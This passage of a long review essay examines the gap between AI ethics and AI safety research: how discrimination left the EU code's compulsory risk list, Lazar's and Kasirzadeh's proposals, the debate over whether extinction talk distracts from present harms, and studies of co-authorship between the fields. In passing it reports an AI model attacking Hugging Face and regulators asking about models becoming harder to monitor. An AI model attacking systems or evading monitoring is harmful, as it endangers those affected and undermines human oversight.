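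The chapter includes some methods from that tradition. Its examples of ways to gather evidence include interviews with lay people and "community consultations", but a company may choose a literature review or a web search instead. The company must also explain in its framework whether outsiders influence the decision to release a model, though answering "no" meets this requirement.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

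The drafters changed the list of compulsory risks as they went along:

| Version | Risks every company had to assess | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same, with automated AI research included under loss of human oversight | Compulsory if illegal |
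| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; manipulation | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |

A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice* reports that signatories had to base their assessments on the first list. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the example of a model that is widely used in high-stakes automated decisions and could illegally discriminate against many people. Companies were required only to consider other risks to fundamental rights, such as invasions of privacy and sexual images of children.

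The third draft also moved discrimination to the optional list. It required risk tiers only for the compulsory risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. A company could therefore release a model without defining how much discrimination would be too much.

The drafters argued that other laws, and other parts of the AI Act, dealt with these risks better. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, found gaps in those laws. The AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply mostly to finished systems, so they may bind a company that supplies software to an employer but cannot redesign the underlying model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators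 have to decide which ones case by case.

CDT's objection has since grown stronger. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU later postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. The drafters had left discrimination partly to those rules, which would now not apply until more than two years after the code came out.

The drafters also had a legal argument. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and discrimination doesn't meet that test if an old, weak model also marks down job applicants for their dialect. CDT replied that the most advanced models reach far more people, and cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. The second draft also weakens the legal argument. It was written under the same test and still made it compulsory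 to assess the risk of discrimination, so the Act did not force the drafters to remove that requirement.

The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the commissioner responsible for technology, opposed any such narrowing. It argued that once the Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk, the company must assess all the systemic risks the model may pose, including those to fundamental rights.

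The final code partly addressed the critics' objections. When companies look for further risks, they must now draw on a long list of examples, including discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and the concentration of power. If a company decides that one of these is a systemic risk of its model, it must set an acceptable level for that risk and may not proceed if the risk exceeds it. It must also describe to the AI Office how it searched for such risks. But a company can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk and assess it no further, which it cannot do with cyberattacks.

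Participation probably changed the wording and the duties attached to the longer list. The timing fits, since the drafters strengthened those duties after the protests in March. But they also removed discrimination from the compulsory list after a round of consultation, and they did not attribute any change in that list to a particular submission in the second or third draft. The four compulsory risks stayed the same from March to July. The thousand participants had less visible effect on the question that mattered most to the rights groups than the drafters' reading of the law did.

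The code's list of risks that companies must assess may have influenced at least one company. Google had signed the code, and Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation two months after the code required companies to assess that risk. The timing doesn't prove a connection.

### Objections from companies

Like civil society groups, the AI platform Hugging Face disliked the list. Its comments on the first draft, *EU AI Act*, argued that there was no scientific consensus on how to deal with the chosen risks. The company said large developers could afford to comply anyway, while small ones that depend on open collaboration would struggle. It also feared that work on these risks would take resources from addressing harms with better evidence. Lazar and Nelson had made a similar point about safety funding, although Hugging Face was a company that the rules might affect.

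Others wanted fewer requirements, including a participant described by Tech Policy Press who argued for lighter duties so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. In response, the drafters simplified compliance for small firms and allowed cheaper methods that work equally well. They also dropped numerical performance indicators, such as a target that companies define an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks they identify. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* notes that the final version contained less detail on risk frameworks and relied more on general principles. General principles stay relevant longer than detailed targets, but it is harder to prove that a company has broken one.

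By August 2025, the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### Thirty-six inspectors

The duties in the Act applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

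OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face a few weeks before these powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for whistleblowers and public complaints, so it depends less on what companies choose to tell it.

The AI Office has few people to follow up on the information it receives. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit, with higher pay and faster hiring.

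*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to go further, through evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. Enforcement had therefore begun by late November, but the Commission was still mainly gathering information.

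### Revising the code

The code provides fairly well for adaptation within each company. Each signatory must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if an incident or a new capability casts doubt on it. Many requirements also refer to the "state of the art", so a test that was good enough in 2025 may no longer satisfy them in 2027. These rules are close to adaptive governance, but they also require companies to consider how they expect to use their models over the next 12 months.

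The code itself is harder to revise. Under the third draft, the AI Office could encourage updates, but signatories would still have to sign them. When the final version came out, the chairs asked the Commission for a way to update it, with reviews about every two years and emergency changes in exceptional cases. Hugging Face had welcomed the idea of regular updates because companies could then focus on immediate risks instead of guessing what AI would be like years later.

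So far the European Commission has mostly interpreted the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their managers and includes a checklist. Such guidance can improve how companies carry out their existing commitments before they sign new ones.

Someone also has to notice when the code needs revision. The chairs warned in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier developments and consider what they meant for the office's work, and they proposed a foresight unit staffed by technical experts. By November 2026 the office was at least presenting reviews of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to its advisory bodies. One of these bodies, the Advisory Forum, had just elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT's European branch as a co-chair and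 was considering whether to advise on AI companions. Civil society therefore continues to have an advisory role.

International opinion may make it harder to restore discrimination to the compulsory list. The Act tells drafters to take international approaches into account, and CDT had cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report to argue for including privacy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the next edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias and privacy. They expected other bodies, including a United Nations panel, to cover broader concerns. To make discrimination a fifth compulsory risk, the Commission would probably have to persuade companies to sign the code again.

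## Philosophical proposals to treat present and catastrophic harms together

Two philosophers have proposed ways of thinking about AI that make it harder to defend the European code's separation of discrimination from catastrophic risks. Seth Lazar, who had called for sociotechnical AI safety in 2023, described a method for studying AI's effects, ordinary or extreme, before they arrive. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that ordinary harms could add up to an extreme one.

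### Lazar's technological horizon

Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, defends thinking ahead about AI against several complaints. One is that people who discuss powerful future AI partly agree with the companies that sell it, and so may spread the companies' hype. Another is that they may draw attention away from the harm AI does now. A third is that if they consider only the worst outcomes, they offer no guidance for the much likelier futures in which humanity survives but AI permanently changes society. A fourth is that they tend towards technological determinism, the belief that a technology's effects on society can be worked out from the technology alone, and so make predictions that fail.

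Lazar wants ethicists to ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's AI gained certain abilities under today's institutions. He wants them to do this instead of predicting how things will turn out overall. The technological horizon is the limit of the futures people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and society. In an earlier paper, *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), Lazar looked five to ten years ahead.

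Lazar's main example is AI agents. Large technology companies already have considerable power over their platforms' users, and agents would extend what those companies can do, so he expects agents to concentrate power further. He treats this as one of several pressures, and one that a developer could counter by building agents that answer to their users.

Lazar thinks such claims cannot contribute to hype because they stay conditional. They also avoid the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticised. But a journalist or an investor can easily drop the "if", so the protection is weaker than Lazar suggests.

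Lazar's evidence that anticipation works comes from algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that machine learning would discriminate if used carelessly, and proposed remedies. Lazar credits them with keeping the harm below what readers of their work might have feared. This is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the warnings.

### A failed forecast about elections

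In 2023 some commentators expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions by itself. Lazar calls this forecast premature, and it failed its first large test, the many national elections of 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation "is not an AI problem".

The forecast was wrong even though it was well within Lazar's horizon, since chatbots and image generators already existed and political scientists know a lot about elections. The forecasters inferred the technology's effect on democracy directly from what it could produce. Using Lazar's method, they would have said only that cheap synthetic content makes it easier to deceive voters, and then asked what else affects whether voters believe it.

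That would have been a better judgement but harder to prove wrong, because a claim that something raises a risk is compatible with almost any result. Lazar himself complains that futurists rarely answer for their past predictions. Ethicists who use his method could make their claims easier to test by naming something measurable between the technology and the outcome, such as the share of voters who believe a particular fake a week before an election.

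### Transformative AI and the horizon

Lazar then asks whether transformative AI lies within the horizon. He defines this as AI that rapidly and radically changes nearly every sector of society, and whose abilities are hard to anticipate in detail. His answer depends on whether such AI will resemble today's systems and whether the rest of the world will be much the same when it arrives. He thinks both are likely enough. He sees a real chance of transformative AI within a decade, probably built by the same companies on a similar architecture, and he considers society fairly stable on a large scale.

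The assumption about society is the weaker one. Less capable systems would probably change jobs, schools and politics before transformative AI arrived, so society by then may differ a lot from the one ethicists studied. Lazar partly accepts this, writing that if AI will affect everything, holding the rest of the world constant is riskier than working out how it would change.

Lazar suggests three ways to proceed. The most cautious is to criticise a company's picture of the future on its own terms. For example, a company may plan to build a safe superintelligence without considering how the public would control it. He argues that such a company endangers democracy even if the system is perfectly safe, because people would lose control over their shared decisions. A bolder approach is to look for assumptions that advanced AI would make false. Political theories assume that people have roughly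 equal abilities and depend on each other, but a software agent could copy itself or merge with another. The most ambitious approach is to write a moral or political theory for a society with such AI.

The cautious approach is probably the most useful for governance, because critics can use it now without making forecasts. It resembles how STS scholars question existing images of the future. But Lazar describes work for philosophers and social scientists, and does not ask the public to help choose which futures to study. His method is therefore stronger on anticipation and reflexivity than on inclusion.

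### From ordinary harms to collapse

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Philosophers have usually imagined a single decisive event. The best-known example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts this "decisive" risk with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from many AI systems gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust until some event triggers a collapse.

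She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. A table pairs each step of the collapse with earlier harms in the scenario that would make it more likely.

| Step | Earlier harms |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents | Criminals have taken over insecure household devices and joined them into AI-run networks |
| Financial markets crash | Automated trading systems amplify each other's reactions |
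| Protests and riots spread | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 |
| Governments cannot restore order or act together | Deepfakes, propaganda and mass surveillance have destroyed trust |
| Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation does not recover | The world economy has split into rival blocs |

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the earlier harms matter. Suppose attackers attempt the same cyberattack on a healthy society and a weakened one, and five steps must follow in sequence for either to collapse. In the healthy society, each step has a one in five chance of happening once the previous one has, so about one attempt in 3,000 ends in collapse. In the weakened society, each step has a four in five chance, so about one attempt in three ends in collapse. Reducing unemployment or restoring trust would then reduce extinction-level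 risk, even though neither involves superintelligence.

Other researchers have described similar paths. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had already suggested ways present-day AI could affect existential risks from other sources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, discusses Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and describes how people could lose influence as AI takes over more work and decisions, until institutions no longer serve them.

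### Monitoring and stress tests

Kasirzadeh would keep central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, and add a network of bodies that each monitor one sector. These bodies would share data so that they can see when harms begin to reinforce each other. Company thresholds do not track these interactions because they apply to one developer's models, while in her scenario the danger comes from many systems together.

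Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, develops the idea by comparing AI with banking. Banks reduced their cash reserves for decades before the financial crisis. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure alerted regulators until the whole system was fragile. After the crisis, central banks made greater use of stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop similar tests for AI. A government might, for example, simulate what would happen to hospitals and benefit offices if the most widely used AI provider went offline for three days. The OECD's incidents monitor would miss this kind of weakness because nothing has failed yet.

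Vredenburgh also explains why the precautionary principle works poorly for risks that accumulate. Suppose a regulator blocks any use of AI that adds more than a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. If each of 1,000 uses adds a one in 100,000 chance, the regulator approves all of them, and the total risk comes to about 1%. To prevent this, the regulator would have to judge the uses together, but the principle does not specify how many decisions to group.

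Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose paper Vredenburgh was commenting on, replied that an ideal version of the principle would still work. It would take into account that each year's development makes AI harder to remove later, and the growing risk would eventually cross the limit. They agree that real politicians would struggle to apply it. Their reply shows how the principle could work in theory, but a regulator would still need to know the total risk.

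### Estimation, recovery and the word "existential"

That total is very hard to estimate. In the invented calculation, lowering each step's chance in the weakened society from four in five to three in five would cut the risk of collapse from one in three to about one in 13. Kasirzadeh replies that her account's complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works, and she calls for simulations and better monitoring. This is a good reason to collect data, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on accumulative risk. Decisive scenarios have a similar problem. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) warns about the limits of "linear" models of AI risk and, like Stirling, distinguishes risk from uncertainty.

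The scenario also starts with a huge cyberattack, which is already a standard worry about frontier AI. If developers and defenders prevented the attack, they would stop the scenario at its first step without doing anything about jobs or surveillance. Kasirzadeh could answer that a weakened society would soon face another trigger, but that claim needs evidence more than any other part of her argument.

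Societies have also recovered from terrible disasters. Kasirzadeh argues that past collapses are a poor guide because the modern world is more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But societies also recovered from the pandemic, and the connections that spread the virus helped scientists share data and vaccines.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario only makes things worse, as if people would watch their society decline without organising against it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in the 1810s, and to American screenwriters, who went on strike and demanded rules on AI. In his view, leaving out such resistance makes the scenario technologically determinist, a fault Lazar also finds in much writing on existential risk. The criticism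 is largely fair, though Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Resistance would not always help, however. The serious social conflict that Jedlička expects over AI could slow its spread, but it could also cause the unrest in Kasirzadeh's third step.

A collapse of this kind meets the usual definition of an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovers, though some people object that it isn't existential. Kasirzadeh's scenario makes irreversible collapse a possibility but doesn't establish how it would become permanent. Vredenburgh would extend the term to a future in which people survive with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues think that no definition is uniquely correct and that different ones suit different purposes. For risk management, the choice of definition matters little. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker version of her hypothesis that concerns catastrophes in general,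 and this is enough to justify a stress test of the power grid.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the existential-risk thesis is mainly an ideological distraction from the power of technology companies. According to Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Stilgoe, who helped write the responsible innovation framework, has complained that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room".

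Häggström points out that the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes a fixed supply of attention. If newspapers print 100 articles about AI each month, 30 more on extinction leave 30 fewer for everything else. But if the fear of extinction makes editors print 200, coverage of bias may grow too. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues question another part of the argument, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment in AI, which then led more people to worry about extinction.

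The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and short summaries about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar.

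Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The next table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms. The p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

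| Experiment | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Second | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Third | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Third | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

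Only one result supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. Participants in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not immediately make people stop caring about bias or job losses. An earlier survey of students, described in BlueDot Impact's *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, found that drawing attention to AI safety increased support for dealing with ethics problems.

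But the participants read a few headlines once, and they could rate one danger highly without rating another lower. A ministry with £10 million for AI research, or a parliament with time for one AI bill, has to choose between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

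Britain's decision to drop bias from AISI's priorities and the European decision to make assessing discrimination risks optional both fit the distraction argument. But either may have had other causes, so they don't establish that fear of catastrophe displaced work on bias and discrimination. Researchers could test this by checking whether public funders spent less on studies of bias after they set up AI safety programmes, and less than similar funders without such programmes.

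Warning about extinction may also be a poor way to win public support for AI safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that more immediate harms, such as threats to jobs and mental health, raise concern more effectively. If they are right, safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about the present harms they are said to crowd out.

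### Reasons to stay separate

Even if the two agendas don't compete for attention, researchers may have reasons to keep them apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, favour working together on shared problems but warn that a "forced synthesis" could dilute independent lines of research. Groups with separate agendas can also form a coalition without first settling their deepest disagreements. But if the fields stay apart, problems that concern both may go unstudied, and one field may rediscover what the other already knows.

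On the ethics side, people who think the catastrophic risk is imaginary have the strongest case for separation. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, called it a "ghost story". On that view, a joint programme would waste money and make the risk seem credible. A company could also use ethical language as cover without changing what it does, a danger that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise.

The safety side's case is about priorities. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that people must urgently confront bias, but he considers it a less serious threat than the possibility that machines will replace humans as the leading intelligence. Someone who shares this view might fear that a joint programme would favour harms that are easier to document. However, Häggström, who mostly researches safety himself, finds that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly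 from ethicists.

In the 2026 version of the essay, Häggström proposes an alliance against "accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The two sides could ally without agreeing on which harm is worse if they supported the same measures, such as outside audits or delaying a particular release, but they would still have to decide how to divide the auditors' time between bias and bioweapons.

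## Measurements of the distance between ethics and safety research

Häggström's proposed alliance would be easier to build if ethics and safety researchers already worked together. Two large studies have tried to measure how far apart they are. One counted who writes papers with whom and found two separate camps. The other compared what the papers are about and found them becoming more alike. These findings are compatible, though the evidence for separate camps is weaker than it appears from the first study's main number.

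### Who writes with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, most of them on machine learning or language processing. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They kept the papers that matched at least one keyword, then had a language model discard those not mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers.

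A paper's score is its safety keywords divided by its total keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A score of 1 means a paper is "pure" safety, 0 means it is pure ethics, and anything in between means it is mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, using all their papers. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

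They report that 83.1% of these ties are between members of the same camp. The camps are of similar size, so the figure would be about 50% if people chose co-authors regardless of camp.

### The authors in the middle

Only 9.5% of the papers are mixed, but 51% of the 4,564 authors are. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as ties between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, and do not explain how they treated the mixed authors.

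Their other figures suggest an answer. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties are with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties are with other ethics authors. If there were 100 ties between the camps, these percentages would imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. In total, 491 of the 591 ties, or 83.1%, would be within a camp. This calculation works only if every tie counts as safety, ethics or a link between the two, with no separate category for mixed authors.

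Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author, someone who has worked on both subjects, to one side. A pure safety author has never written a paper with an ethics keyword, so cannot have shared one with a pure ethics author. Without mixed authors, there would be no ties between the camps, and the share of ties within a camp would be 100% rather than 83.1%. If they did assign mixed authors to sides, the 83.1% includes many ties between mixed authors.

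The scoring also makes co-authors look alike. Suppose two people have two papers each, one of which they wrote together. That paper supplies about half of each person's score, so they will tend to be placed in the same camp even if they didn't consider camps when deciding to work together. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with shuffled labels or rewired ties, but both changes break the link between a shared paper and a shared label, so neither corrects for this. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers written without the other.

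Errors in the keywords probably have the opposite effect, making the two camps look closer than they are. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which many ethics papers also use. In a trial on 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the safety keywords wrongly picked up 41.3% of the papers they should have ignored, and the ethics keywords 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still decided which camp a paper belonged to, so random mistakes mix papers from one camp into the other.

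The gap between 50% and 83.1% is large, so the camps are probably real. But these numbers don't show how much of the gap reflects a preference for one's own side, and the finding that half the regular authors have touched on both subjects deserves as much attention as the 83.1%.

### Bridges between the camps

Roytburg and Miller also measured how the camps connect by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between pairs of authors, one from each camp. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the exchange between the camps is fragile and depends on a few people.

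The table compares this result with two kinds of random network. The first keeps the same co-authors but assigns the safety and ethics labels at random. The second keeps each author's number of co-authors but changes who they are.

| Share of chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
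| the top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| the top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

With meaningless labels in place of "ethics" and "safety", the top 1% of people still appear in 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else. The divide between ethics and safety adds about five percentage points. *What holds AI safety together?*, for which social science students analyzed 200 safety papers, found the same structure within safety research, where a small group of researchers with several affiliations connects the network.

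The fall to 0.0% is less dramatic than it looks because the top 1% is only about 46 people, and removing the 100 best-connected authors probably removes all of them. The same fall occurs in both random networks.

Ethics researchers are also far apart from each other in these chains. Within five steps, 23.6% of safety–safety pairs are connected, compared with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs and 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs. By seven steps, the difference between pairs in the same camp and pairs in different camps is no longer statistically significant. The overall structure is closer to a fairly dense safety community and a scattered ethics one than to two tight groups.

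### Papers that grow alike

In the March 2026 version of their study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the safety papers came from an existing collection and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Software converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which the researchers used to measure how similar the two groups were in each year. The groups became more similar over time, mainly because the safety papers moved closer to the ethics papers.

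They then sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discuss. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance, but often for different reasons. Ethics researchers want an explanation that lets someone who was refused a loan challenge the decision, while safety researchers more often want to see inside a model so that they can monitor and control it. Ethics papers tend to treat governance as a way to hold somebody liable, and safety papers as a way to keep systems reliable.

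Safety papers still almost never use participatory methods, in which the people affected help to design or judge a system. However, they are the only papers that try to imagine the world after artificial general intelligence. In the terms of responsible innovation, ethics research has inclusion but lacks long-range anticipation, and the reverse is true of safety research.

Ethics and safety papers can become more similar in wording even if researchers in the two fields don't collaborate. Before ChatGPT, a typical ethics paper might have been about a hiring algorithm and a typical safety paper about a simulated robot, but now both may be about the same chatbot. For example, one team might study whether outsiders can trick a benefits chatbot into revealing personal records, while another studies whether it gives worse answers to people who write in dialect. Their abstracts would share many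 words, such as "chatbot", "claimants", "evaluation" and "harm", but the teams might never have met or read each other's work.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may also have made papers on all subjects sound more alike. Comparing the ethics papers with papers on, for example, computer vision would help to test this. If those two groups had converged as fast as the ethics and safety papers, the trend would be little evidence of a change specific to safety research.

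The sorting may also contain mistakes, because one author assigned all the risks and remedies from titles and abstracts alone, with no second reader to check them. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk also gives her some interest in finding common ground. On the other hand, the study excluded self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, the programme Lazar and Nelson had asked for, and so left out some of the research most likely to connect the two fields.

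### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways an ethics or safety researcher can deal with the other field, based on whether the work engages with that field's arguments and whether it integrates the two fields' concerns. In a later version of the study, with five more ethics papers, they had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on both criteria and treated scores of 3 or 4 as high.

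| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation: discrediting the other side | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement: leaving the other side's arguments alone | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: pursuing both agendas side by side | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
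| Critical bridging: working on a shared problem while stating the disagreements | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Confrontational papers are rare, despite the public quarrels of 2023. One example is the argument that fears of losing control of AI assume AI works better than it often does. Such papers are more common in ethics than in safety research, which fits Häggström's impression that ethics researchers tell safety researchers to step back more often than the reverse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value in confrontation because it can expose whose evidence counts and who gets funded.

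Ethics and safety research overlap most often on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and 25% with teaching models what people prefer, compared with about 10% of the disengaged papers for each topic. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

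The 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged are not necessarily hostile to the other field or neglectful of it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets that label if it simply stays on its own subject, and an audit of a hospital algorithm has no obvious reason to discuss superintelligence. The share of papers that never refer to the other field, 75% in ethics and 60% in safety, is a better sign of distance. It is also the closest either study comes to counting citations.

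The small numbers in the table are rough. When the researchers scored 272 papers, agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the language model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figures are not an independent check. Only 100 of the 272 papers were randomly sampled from the disengaged ones. Even if all 100 had been classified correctly, as many as 3% of all disengaged papers could still have been misclassified, which is about 100 papers and more than the total number of bridging papers found.

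### Shared conferences, different evidence

The two studies also chose their ethics papers differently. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva (2026) with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by main subject. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took theirs only from specialist ethics conferences, so they probably missed much of the technical work on fairness and privacy that most resembles safety research.

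In Silva's count, safety papers grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which made up 6.0%. Researchers from both fields attend the same general conferences, but only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences.

The two fields also use different evidence. About 1% of the safety papers study people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers, and 0.4% audit a system, compared with 4.9%. About 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the safety papers mentions Black communities. Silva acknowledges that the definitions partly produce such contrasts, because a paper on social bias normally counts as ethics. The difference in methods depends less on the definitions and agrees with what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found about participation.

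*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the distance between the two fields, drawing on a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviews with 17. Respondents in technical, social and governance research mostly agreed on how severe four risks were, including biased decisions and human extinction. All groups wanted to do more research with people than they were doing. The main obstacles were time and money. One interviewee had designed a study that would have cost $300,000 and lost the grant for it, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000.

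Researchers' attitudes also contribute to this distance. Technical researchers valued studies of people less than social researchers did and collaborated least across disciplines. A doctoral student described disguising social questions as ordinary AI research to satisfy a supervisor. A woman in a theoretical group feared that colleagues would dismiss studies of people as "'woman' research".

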